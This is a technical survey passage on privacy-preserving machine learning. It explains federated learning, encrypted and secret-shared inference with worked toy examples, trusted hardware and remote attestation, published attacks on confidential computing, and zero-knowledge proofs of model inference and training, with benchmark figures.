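*Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* (Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, smaller deployment that connected three German hospitals to train a model that outlines tissue on microscope slides. On bowel-cancer slides, the model's average Dice score was 0.754, compared with 0.719 for a model trained on the pooled data, but there were only 12 training cases. Scores at individual hospitals ranged from 0.691 to 0.822. The slides came from public datasets, so the project tested the network connections more than the use of private patient data.

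### Evidence about data that nobody may inspect

A safety case has to show that the training data covers the conditions in which the system will operate and that the labels are accurate. The German heart study shows how hard this is when the data stays at each site. Some hospitals could not export all their scans, and the number available ranged from 20 at one hospital to 3,001 at another. At least one set of labels had the upper and lower septum points swapped.

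Tölle and colleagues found the swap without seeing any scans, by comparing the positions of the labelled points across hospitals. This worked because hearts have similar anatomy. Pedestrians, by contrast, can appear almost anywhere in a street image, and if an annotator overlooks one, there is no label to compare.

Dropouts can also make the data less representative. Secure aggregation correctly gives 8 when C drops out, but the model learns nothing from C in that round. If cars in rural areas often lose their connection, the model will learn less from unlit country roads.

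Developers can collect some evidence without collecting the images. Cars could use secure aggregation to report how many night scenes with children they have recorded. But if the cars' own detectors do the counting, the total will leave out scenes where the detectors miss the children. Independent reviewers could check a random sample of scans at each of eight hospitals, but could not do this for a million cars. *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, a review, recommends that participants keep training logs and agree on who approves model updates. Logs can show which clients contributed to a release, but not whether those clients' labels were right.

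A separate test set that engineers are allowed to inspect gives more direct evidence about the finished model. The test set needs enough examples of each hazardous scene, so the developer still has to collect and label rare scenes centrally, even if the training images never leave the cars.

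## Inference on encrypted and secret-shared data

Federated learning keeps training images where they are stored, but people who use a finished model on a company's server still have to send their data to that server. A hospital might want to run a company's cancer model on its scans without showing them to the company. The company can run the model on encrypted scans with homomorphic encryption, or several servers can run it on secret shares of each scan with secure multi-party computation.

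### Calculating with encrypted numbers

A popular homomorphic encryption scheme for neural networks is CKKS, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives its formulas, and a toy version with small numbers shows how they work. Suppose the client's secret key is 7, and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000,000, called the modulus. The client wants the server to add and multiply 0.2 and 0.3.

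1. **Encode.** The client multiplies each number by 1,000 and rounds it, which gives 200 and 300.
2. **Encrypt.** For each encoded number *m*, the client picks a large random number *a* and a small random error *e*, and calculates *b* = *m* + *e* − 7*a*. The ciphertext is the pair (*a*, *b*). With *a* = 123,456 and *e* = 1, the ciphertext for 200 is (123,456, 136,009). With *a* = 654,321 and *e* = −2, the ciphertext for 300 is (654,321, 420,051).
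3. **Add.** The server adds the pairs and gets (777,777, 556,060). The client decrypts this by calculating *b* + 7*a*, which wraps around to 499, or 0.499. The correct answer is 0.5, and the difference comes from the two errors.
4. **Multiply.** Multiplying the ciphertexts multiplies the hidden numbers: 201 × 298 = 59,898. The scale is now 1,000 × 1,000, so the server divides by 1,000 to get about 60, which stands for 0.06. This step also divides the modulus by 1,000.
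5. **Refresh.** The modulus is now only 1,000, so even 60 × 60 would not fit. The server therefore uses bootstrapping: it carries out the decryption formula on encrypted data, with an encrypted copy of the key, and gets a ciphertext with a larger modulus.

Bootstrapping allows more multiplications, but it does not restore lost precision and adds a small error, so the client always decrypts an approximate answer.

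The key in this example is easy to guess. The real scheme typically replaces each number with a polynomial that has 65,536 coefficients, and its security depends on how hard it is to recover the key from equations that contain small random errors. One ciphertext can then hold 32,768 numbers, and the server can add or multiply all of them at once.

### Replacing activation functions with polynomials

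CKKS can only add, multiply and move numbers around within a ciphertext. These operations are enough to compute a neural network's weighted sums, but not the activation functions that alternate with them. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, which requires a comparison. Language models also use softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and requires exponentials and division. Engineers therefore replace these functions with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication.

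For inputs between −1 and 1, the quadratic that fits ReLU most closely is 0.5*x*² + 0.5*x* + 0.0625. Its error is at most 0.0625 in that range but grows quickly outside it.

| Input | ReLU | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 45.06 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 10 | 55.06 |

A higher-degree polynomial can fit better or cover a wider range, but it needs more multiplications and often more bootstrapping. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, cite a bound under which the degree needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the width of the range. In their strictest setting, the polynomials for one activation function had an average degree of 64.

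Language models are hard to approximate with polynomials because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest, and the polynomial has to cover the whole range. Park and colleagues reduce these extremes by putting special tokens before the prompt and by rotating the model's internal values, which spreads a large value over many positions.

For softmax, Fan and colleagues first divide the scores by a power of two, so that a low-degree polynomial can replace the exponential. They then undo the division by repeatedly squaring the weights and rescaling them to sum to 1. For example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16 after squaring, and 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling, which are the weights softmax would give for scores twice as large. The rescaling needs another polynomial, because CKKS cannot divide by an encrypted number.

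The client can avoid polynomial approximations of activation functions by computing those functions itself. In *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), the client decrypts each weighted sum, applies the exact activation function and encrypts the output. The client therefore has to stay connected and exchange data with the server at every layer that has an activation function.

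### One multiplication on secret shares

Secure multi-party computation can work on shares like those in secure aggregation. Each party's share is a random-looking number, and the shares add up to the secret. Parties can add two secrets by adding their own shares, but to multiply them they also need a triple, which consists of two random secrets *a* and *b* and their product *c*. A trusted dealer or a separate protocol prepares the triple in advance.

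Suppose two parties want to multiply *x* = 7 and *y* = 3 modulo 31, where results wrap around at 31. Their triple is (4, 9, 5), in which the third number is the product of the first two, since 4 × 9 = 36 wraps around to 5.

| Value | Party 1's share | Party 2's share | Sum modulo 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 20 | 18 | 7 |
| *y* | 11 | 23 | 3 |
| *a* | 14 | 21 | 4 |
| *b* | 12 | 28 | 9 |
| *c* | 10 | 26 | 5 |
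| *d* = *x* − *a* | 6 | 28 | 3 |
| *f* = *y* − *b* | 30 | 26 | 25 |
| *xy* | 6 | 15 | 21 |

The parties exchange their shares of *d* and *f*, so both learn that *d* = 3 and *f* = 25. Each then calculates its share of *c* + *db* + *fa* + *df*, which equals *xy* because *x* = *a* + *d* and *y* = *b* + *f*. Only party 1 adds the *df* term. Party 1 gets 10 + 3 × 12 + 25 × 14 + 3 × 25 = 471, which wraps around to 6. Party 2 gets 26 + 3 × 28 + 25 × 21 = 635, which wraps around to 15. The two shares add up to 21.

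Neither party learns 7, 3 or 21. Party 1 knows that *x* − *a* is 3, but *a* was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 30, so *x* could be any of them too. The parties must use a new triple for each multiplication. If they used the same *a* for two secrets, subtracting the opened values would reveal the difference between the secrets.

This protocol is safe against honest-but-curious parties, which follow the rules but try to learn what they can from the numbers they receive. A malicious party may break the rules undetected. For example, if party 2 reports 16 instead of 15, the result becomes 22.

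Protocols designed for malicious parties often attach a tag to each secret, equal to the secret multiplied by a key that neither party knows. A party that adds 1 to the secret must also add the key to the tag to avoid detection. If the key had 31 possible values, the party would guess it once in 31 attempts on average, but real protocols use much larger numbers, so a guess almost never succeeds. These checks add work. *FuseFSS* (2026), a recent system that splits a language model's calculations between two servers, assumes honest-but-curious parties. Even protocols designed for malicious parties do not protect the secrets if all the parties collude.

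### Measured speed and accuracy

The table shows some of the fastest measured times for inference under homomorphic encryption. ResNet-20 is a small image classifier, run here on the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10. BERT-Base is a model for classifying text. Llama-3-8B is a language model with 8 billion weights, and its times cover only the work before it produces its first output token. GPUs are the processors that run most large neural networks. The ResNet-20 times and all the unencrypted times come from *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The other encrypted times come from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

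| Model and input | Encrypted, one GPU | Encrypted, eight GPUs | GPU for encrypted runs | Unencrypted, one B200 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, one image | 0.456 s | 0.298 s | B200 | 0.002 s |
| BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 15.0 s | 4.94 s | H100 | 0.005 s |
| Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 85.3 s | 21.6 s | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.02 s |

*TurboFHE* also cites a time of 20 seconds for Llama-3-8B on Sylph, a hand-tuned system. Generating text takes much longer. Park and colleagues needed 33 seconds per output token for the similarly sized Llama-2-7B on eight cheaper GPUs, so a 100-token answer would take about 55 minutes.

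Jayashankar and colleagues' encrypted Llama took 241 seconds on a single B200, about 12,000 times as long as the unencrypted model. The survey *SoK* by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) similarly puts the gap at roughly four orders of magnitude and calls encrypted inference impractical for many applications in which a person waits for an answer. All four researchers work at Duality Technologies, which develops homomorphic encryption software, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

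The loss of accuracy is often small. Jayashankar and colleagues' encrypted models matched the accuracy of the unencrypted versions, at 91.4% for ResNet-20 and, on a test of textual reasoning, 69.3% for BERT-Base. Deeper image models can lose more. In *FHEON* (2025), ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 74.4%. Fan and colleagues found that polynomials raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79. However, they tested only 1,016 tokens, ran the polynomials without encryption and left the figure for the encrypted model blank.

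Slow inference also limits testing. *FHEON* took 403 seconds to classify one image with ResNet-20, so 10,000 test images would take almost 47 days on the same machine. Developers can process images in batches, but the average time per image then understates the wait for a result. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) reports 29.25 seconds per image for a batch of 32, but no results are available until the whole batch finishes after 936 seconds.

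Homomorphic encryption needs few rounds of communication, but its ciphertexts and keys are large. With Jayashankar and colleagues' settings, a ciphertext can be as large as about 24 megabytes, whereas a CIFAR-10 image takes 3 kilobytes. The server also needs special keys to multiply and rearrange encrypted values, and these typically total 10–50 gigabytes. A client would need about 13 to 67 minutes to upload them at 100 megabits per second, though later requests can use the same keys.

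In multi-party computation, communication between the parties can take most of the time. Jayashankar and colleagues cite 91 seconds for BERT-Base inference on a local network with BOLT, which combines multi-party computation with homomorphic encryption. Adding parties slows the calculation even without network delay. In *Federated Inference* (2026), small models took less than a second with two parties and several seconds with five.

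Special chips may narrow the gap. *NPUFHE* (2026) ran encrypted ResNet-20 in 9.87 seconds on an Ascend AI processor, compared with 810.70 seconds on one CPU core. Intel has demonstrated Heracles, a chip designed for homomorphic encryption. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that the chip performs the encryption scheme's underlying mathematical operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core server processor. Those figures do not cover a whole neural network, and Itdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* describes the chip as closer to a proof of concept than a useful product.

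### The encrypted model is not the tested model

The encrypted version of a pedestrian detector uses polynomials in place of some of the original functions, so tests of the original detector do not cover it. The two versions may have similar average accuracy but disagree about particular images, because the errors the encrypted version introduces can offset the ones it corrects.

The larger danger comes from inputs outside the range over which the polynomials were fitted. Fan and colleagues recorded the smallest and largest values that reached each function on sample text, then widened that range by a factor of 1.2. They state that sample data cannot guarantee that all future inputs will stay within it. Jayashankar and colleagues leave the effect of unusual and adversarial inputs on such polynomials to future work.

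Developers might fit the detector's polynomials using images of ordinary streets in daylight. Low sun or oncoming headlights could then push an internal value far outside the fitted range, and a polynomial like the one in the ReLU table would return 45 where the tested function returned 0. The next layer would receive a value far outside its own range, so the error could grow. The server cannot raise an alarm because it cannot read the values.

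Developers should therefore treat the polynomial version as a separate release. They can run it without encryption, which is much faster, on the full test set, including rare and hazardous scenes, and record how close each value comes to the edge of its range. They can then use a smaller number of encrypted runs to measure how much error the encryption adds. The signature on the release should cover the polynomials' coefficients as well as the weights.

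### The server may run the wrong calculation

Homomorphic encryption hides the client's data from the server but does not let the client check what the server computed. In the toy example, the server could add 500 to the second number of the ciphertext for 0.2, and the client would decrypt 0.701 without any warning. The server could also run last year's weights by mistake, use a cheaper model to save money, or return an encryption of "no pedestrian" for every image. The threat models of Jayashankar et al. and Fan et al. exclude servers that break the protocol.

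A client can mix in test images with known answers, which the server cannot tell from real ones by their content. If the server returns wrong answers to 10% of requests at random, the client has a 99.5% chance of detecting this with 50 test images. But the client would probably miss a single wrong answer, and one missed tumour can kill a patient. A zero-knowledge proof could cover each answer, but would require more computation.

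Sending decrypted CKKS results back to the server, for example in monitoring logs, can also put the client's secret key at risk. The results contain traces of the encryption error, and in 2020 researchers showed that these traces could reveal the key under some settings of four widely used software libraries. The libraries' developers have since added countermeasures.

### Deadlines and uses that can wait

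If a car's camera takes ten images a second, the detector has 100 milliseconds to process each one. The unencrypted detector that Zhang and colleagues tested took 39 milliseconds. Encrypted ResNet-20 only classifies tiny photographs, and it takes 298 milliseconds on eight data-centre GPUs. A car at 45 miles per hour travels 6 metres in that time. *Orion* (2023) describes encrypted object detection on an image of 448 by 448 pixels, but its model has about 500 times as many weights as ResNet-20.

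A braking function cannot wait that long or depend on a connection to a remote server. It also has little need for this kind of privacy, because a detector inside the car does not have to send its images to anyone.

Jayashankar and colleagues suggest uses where a delay of seconds or minutes is acceptable: a hospital assessing a patient's genetic risk of disease, a bank screening transactions for money laundering, or a company checking its private source code for security flaws. A carmaker could also ask an outside company to search encrypted footage overnight for pedestrians that the carmaker's annotators missed. When an application needs both privacy and a quick answer, trusted execution environments are usually the faster choice.

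## Trusted hardware and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment lets a server compute on unencrypted data at close to full speed, inside a region that the rest of the machine cannot read. A hospital that sends scans to such a server must trust the processor's manufacturer, which homomorphic encryption would not require.

### What the hardware isolates, and from whom

Cloud companies divide each server among their customers with a hypervisor, a program that runs several virtual machines at once. The hypervisor can normally read all of the virtual machines' memory, and so can an administrator or intruder who controls it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hypervisor cannot read. Intel's older SGX protects part of a single program in a similar way.

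The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives. Encryption alone does not stop the hypervisor from overwriting a block of memory or swapping it for another. According to *Mior* (2026), AMD's processors therefore also use a table that records who owns each block and what access they have.

All the software inside the virtual machine can still read the data, so a bug in its operating system or in the program that runs the model can leak a scan. The cloud company can also switch the machine off at any time, which matters if a medical device is waiting for an answer.

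### Checking a server from a distance

The hospital cannot see which program the server is running. Remote attestation gives it evidence before it sends anything:

1. **Measure.** When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. The resulting digest is called the measurement.
2. **Add a key.** The software creates a pair of keys and puts the public one in the attestation report. The hospital also supplies a fresh random number for the report, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
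3. **Sign.** The processor signs the report with a private attestation key. A chain of certificates links this key to the manufacturer.
4. **Compare.** The hospital's software checks the signature and certificates, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
5. **Release.** If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the scan with the public key from the report. The model's owner can use the same check before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

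If an attacker changes the program to save a copy of every scan, the measurement no longer matches the expected value. The hospital can get the expected value from the software company's signed release, or calculate it by building the program from reviewed source code.

A server often loads the model weights after the virtual machine has started. The measurement then covers them only if the measured program contains their digest and rejects any weights that don't match it.

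Large models also need a GPU, which the processor's encryption does not automatically cover. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts the connection to the processor and, in newer systems, the connections between GPUs. The user checks separate reports for the virtual machine and the GPU, and the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after both checks succeed.

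### The cost for language models

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares protected and unprotected runs on one server with Intel TDX and eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in showing low overhead, but they also report cases where the overhead was high.

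| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text, 72 billion weights, patched software | 1 | Usually about 1% of throughput or less |
| Generating text, 229 billion weights, patched software | 4 | 1.5% of throughput |
| Generating text, 229 billion weights, patched software | 8 | About 3% of throughput |
| Generating text, 8 billion weights, standard software | 1 | 34–39% of throughput |
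| Training, 41 billion weights | 8 | 13% more time per step |
| Training, about 43 billion weights, only some active at a time | 8 | 11% more time per step |

Calculations on the GPU take almost no extra time in confidential mode. Most of the overhead comes from communication, including the commands the processor sends to the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer. One language model needed about 185 commands per generation step, which adds about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5 milliseconds. Larger batches spread this delay over more requests, and software can avoid most of it by recording the commands once and replaying them as a group.

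The 34–39% loss has a related cause. Standard software normally copies each new token back from the GPU while the next calculation runs, but confidential mode makes it wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid's patch moves the copying to a separate worker.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs lowers transfer speeds by about 10–18%, and software cannot remove this slowdown. It affects training more than text generation, because GPUs that share a training job exchange results constantly. Text generation slows less when answers are longer, because processing the prompt involves heavy traffic and makes up a smaller share of the work. With eight GPUs, protection reduced throughput by 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens but by only about 1% for answers of 2,048.

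Earlier measurements on NVIDIA's H100 vary just as widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found throughput losses of 4–8%. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a server that repeatedly swapped models in and out of the GPU. Throughput was 45–70% higher with confidential mode off, mainly because confidential mode encrypts and decrypts each model as it loads.

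None of these tests involved a pedestrian detector. If a detector needed 200 commands per image, the 12-microsecond delay per command would add 2.4 milliseconds to the 39 milliseconds that Zhang and colleagues measured. The total would be within a 100-millisecond limit, but a car's processor may behave differently from a data-centre GPU.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone's own models. The company's overview, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes servers built with Apple's own chips and a reduced operating system. Administrators cannot log in to a running server remotely, and only certain predefined measurements and log entries can leave it. The server deletes each request after answering it. At every restart, it creates new storage keys and discards the old ones, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

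Apple publishes the measurement of every production release in a public log that, like Sigstore's, cannot be changed without detection. An iPhone encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. To run a version that copied users' requests, Apple would have to list that version publicly or defeat the attestation.

Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of listing it. Researchers can then check that the software matches the log and look for flaws. According to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024), they can also run, modify and debug a release on a Mac. But they have source code for only some components, and a harmful release could run for weeks before they received a copy. Apple also builds the servers, certifies their keys and writes the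 iPhone software that checks them, so users still have to trust Apple for all three.

Apple's design assumes that an attacker might gain physical access to a server and break into it. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and the iPhone encrypts each request for only a small group of servers. An attacker who controls one server could read some requests but could not direct a chosen person's requests to it. Apple also photographs the servers' components at high resolution during manufacture and fits a tamper switch.

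In 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. According to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, a permanent ledger will list every Google machine in the service. Attestation of components that could leak user data must rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple introduced these protections gradually during a preview in summer 2026.

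Google's own service, Private AI Compute, gave outsiders less to check when it launched in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company publishes digests of its server software but leaves outside inspection of the attestation evidence to future releases. A digest can show that the software has changed, but not what it does. Google paid the security firm NCC Group for a review of about 100 working days. In their report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose users' data. They consider this risk unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the requests.

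### Attacks on the memory bus

A server's processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, which it reaches through a connection called the memory bus. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a memory module and the rest of the server.

| Attack | Cost of the device | Memory type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | $50 | DDR4 | Reads and changes memory protected by Intel SGX; also breaks AMD SEV-SNP |
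| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | DDR4 | Recovers Intel SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Extracts keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | Under $200 | DDR5 | Takes over virtual machines on Intel TDX and forges attestation reports; has a more limited effect on AMD SEV-SNP |

The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks only observe traffic on the memory bus. The processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext every time. An attacker who can match ciphertexts to values can build a dictionary, as Intel describes, and use it to recover secret keys.

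Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with the data. Battering RAM redirects memory addresses to locations the attacker controls. DDRop causes an error that makes the memory module discard a write, then hides the warning from the processor. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) compare the memory to a locked notebook without dates or page numbers, whose owner cannot tell that the latest entry is missing.

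A stolen attestation key can harm people who have never used the machine it came from. An attacker can use it to sign a report that an ordinary, unprotected computer is running the expected software, and the hospital's check in step 4 will pass. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail researchers also used stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection, which would let an attacker run AI workloads without any protection. Apple's ledger should make such attacks harder in Google's data centres, because a key from an unlisted machine should not be accepted there.

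All four attacks require physical access. DDRop also requires control of the server's software, but installing the device takes only minutes. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their threat models. According to SC Media, neither company planned a fix for TEE.fail. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* adds that no simple software patch can stop DDRop.

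Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is easier to justify in a guarded data centre than elsewhere. But the cloud company's own staff can still reach the machines, and confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from those staff.

### Attacks without physical access

Some recent attacks fall within the threat model because they need only software. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which attacks SEV-SNP while the server starts. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that a cloud company controls the server's startup firmware, and that malicious firmware can change how data travels inside the processor. The processor then fails to set up the table that records who owns which memory, but still reports success. The hypervisor can then read and change memory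 that SEV-SNP is supposed to protect, and forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time in the researchers' tests.

AMD issued firmware updates, and in September 2026 *Mior* described another attack on the same internal connections. The attack makes the processor's security unit write its data to a device the attacker controls instead of to memory, so the unit's checks pass but the protections never take effect.

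Attestation can help customers insist on patches. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* say users can confirm the fix for an earlier AMD flaw from the version number in the attestation report. The hospital's software should therefore reject reports that show outdated firmware or unexpected measurements. This does not help with flaws that are not yet public. ETH Zurich told AMD about Fabricked eight months before it became public, and a customer who checked every report during that time could not have known about the flaw.

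Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found another weakness, which lets an attacker divert an attested connection to a compromised machine without the client noticing. The attack is possible because the attestation evidence identifies the software but not the particular server. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the team tried seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

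### Attestation in cars and medical devices

Attestation could help a carmaker confirm that each car runs the detector release covered by its safety case. This would catch a failed update or old weights installed by a garage. But a valid report, like a valid signature, only identifies the code and weights. It does not show how well they work or whether the camera lens is dirty. The report describes the software at startup, so it may not change if an attacker later exploits a bug in the running program.

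Threat models for trusted hardware usually exclude physical attacks, which makes them poorly suited to cars. A car's owner can keep it in a private garage for years, and may want to unlock a paid feature or disable a system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. A clinic or patient may have similar access to a medical device. The published attacks used servers, whereas a car's memory chips are often soldered to the circuit board. This makes it harder to insert an interposer, but does not justify leaving the owner out of the threat model.

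A memory attack could also create a hazard directly. If an attacker used a device like DDRop to discard the latest camera image before the detector read it, the detector might process an earlier image of an empty road and miss a pedestrian. The researchers did not test this. The detector's attestation measurement would still be correct, but a separate sensor with its own computer could notice the pedestrian.

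Carmakers also have to plan for processors that stay in use after the chip manufacturer stops supporting them. An operator can keep a server offline until someone installs a security patch, but a car may be on the road when its attestation check fails. Disabling emergency braking because a firmware update is late could endanger more people than the flaw the update fixes.

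## Zero-knowledge proofs of training and inference

A hospital that sends scans to a company's cancer model cannot tell which model produced the answer. As Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT*, a provider may save money by running a smaller model than the one it advertises. The hospital cannot check an answer by running the model itself because the company keeps the weights secret. A regulator has a similar problem when a carmaker claims that the detector in a crashed car was the one it had tested.

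A company can keep its model's weights secret and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, which lets a hospital check mathematically that the stated model produced the answer. Attestation gives similar evidence with less computation, but the hospital must trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Freivalds' check

Most of a neural network's running time goes to matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes far less work than computing it. Freivalds' algorithm shows why. Suppose matrix *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a server instead returns *C*, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

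1. The client picks a random vector *r*, here (2, 3).
2. It calculates *Br* = (28, 38), and then *A*(*Br*) = (104, 236).
3. It calculates *Cr* = (104, 239). The results differ, so the claim is false.

The client only multiplies matrices by vectors. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, while ordinary matrix multiplication takes 69 billion.

The check misses this error only if the second entry of *r* is 0. In general, if *C* is wrong, *C* − *AB* has at least one nonzero entry. Once the client has picked the rest of *r*, only one value of the entry that multiplies this nonzero entry can hide the error. If the client picks each entry of *r* from *p* equally likely values, the chance of missing an error is at most 1/*p*. With entries of 0 or 1 it is at most 1/2, and 20 repetitions cut it to about one in a million.

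The server must commit to its answer before it learns *r*. If it knew that *r* was (2, 3), it could claim a second row of (46, 48), which passes because 46 × 2 + 48 × 3 = 236.

### From secret weights to a short proof

Freivalds' check requires the client to have both matrices, and one of them usually contains the secret weights. Zero-knowledge systems keep the idea of a random test but add steps to hide the weights:

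1. **Commit to the weights.** The company publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights. It cannot switch to other weights later without failing the check against this fingerprint.
2. **Turn the model into arithmetic.** Proof systems use a finite field, typically the whole numbers up to a large prime, where results wrap around. The company rounds the model's values to whole numbers and writes each layer as additions and multiplications.
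3. **Look up the activations.** Functions such as softmax are hard to express this way. The company instead proves that each input and output it used appears as a pair in a public table. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, uses tables with 65,536 entries.
4. **Produce the proof.** Many systems check matrix products with the sumcheck protocol, which tests a claimed sum by random challenges. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A false claim survives only if a challenge happens to hide the error.
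5. **Verify.** The hospital checks the proof against the commitment, its scan and the answer.

Arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number can let a false claim pass verification. If numbers wrap at 31, 33 and 2 count as the same number, so a dishonest company could substitute one for the other. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by limiting the size of every value in the calculation.

The hospital also has to know that the commitment belongs to the tested model. The evaluation team can confirm this by including the commitment in the release it signs.

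### Research across the pipeline

Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, reviewed proof protocols and identified five desirable properties for machine learning:

- **Non-interactivity:** the prover sends one proof that anyone can check later, with no exchange of messages.
- **Transparent setup:** the system needs no secret values at the start. If someone keeps the secrets from a trusted setup, they can forge proofs.
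- **Standard representations:** different tools can use the same description of a computation.
- **Succinctness:** proofs are small and quick to check.
- **Post-quantum security:** a quantum computer should not be able to break the protocol.

These properties often conflict. Groth16, a widely used protocol, produces very small proofs but needs a trusted setup and would not withstand attacks by a quantum computer. STARKs, another family, avoid both problems but produce larger proofs.

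Scaramuzza and colleagues sorted 17 works on machine learning by pipeline stage. Two covered data and preprocessing, four covered training and the scores measured immediately afterwards, twelve covered inference, and four covered metrics in service. The total exceeds 17 because some works covered several stages. The review excluded papers on federated learning, so it undercounts work on training. Even so, the early stages, where labels can be missing and attackers can poison the data, had received little attention.

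### The cost of proving an answer

The table compares newer systems with zkLLM, the earlier reference point for large models, which dates from 2024. The timings for the first three systems come from Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The figures for FlashProve, Anthropic's system, come from Solberg, who built the rival system Sable.

| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time | Proof size | Hardware |
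|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Under 200 kB | A100 GPU |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 32 tokens | 21.8 s | 101 kB | Server CPU |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | A whole generated text | Up to 174 tokens per minute | Not given | Server CPU |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s on average, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | H100 GPU |
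| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | RTX PRO 6000 GPU |

Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token. Part of that gain comes from a newer GPU. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a little about the calculation, and about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one output token.

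Proving is slow partly because the proof has to account for every intermediate value in the network, which also takes a lot of memory. When Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on a model with only 270 million weights, its use of main memory grew from 60 GB for 64 tokens to 260 GB for 1,024. Checking is much faster than proving, though a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens still takes 19 seconds to check on one CPU core.

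None of these systems proved the outputs of a pedestrian detector. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an output as to compute it. At that rate, a detector that processes an image in 39 milliseconds would need 1.6 to 2 seconds per image for the proof, and proving an hour of driving at ten images a second would take 16 to 20 hours. A carmaker could not prove each output before the car brakes, but after a crash it could prove the outputs from the preceding few seconds.

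### Proving how a model was trained

A proof of training has to cover every step, including each gradient calculation and weight update. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training is often randomised and that each step depends on the ones before. The table gives resource requirements collected by Xia and colleagues and by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*.

| System | What the proof covers | Weights | Proving time |
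|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Training an image classifier, VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 882 s per step |
| ZKAudit | Training an image classifier, MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | 328 s per step |
| VeriLoRA | Training a small add-on to a language model | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s per step |
| Confidential-DPproof | Training a simple classifier with differential privacy | 41,000 | 100 hours in total |

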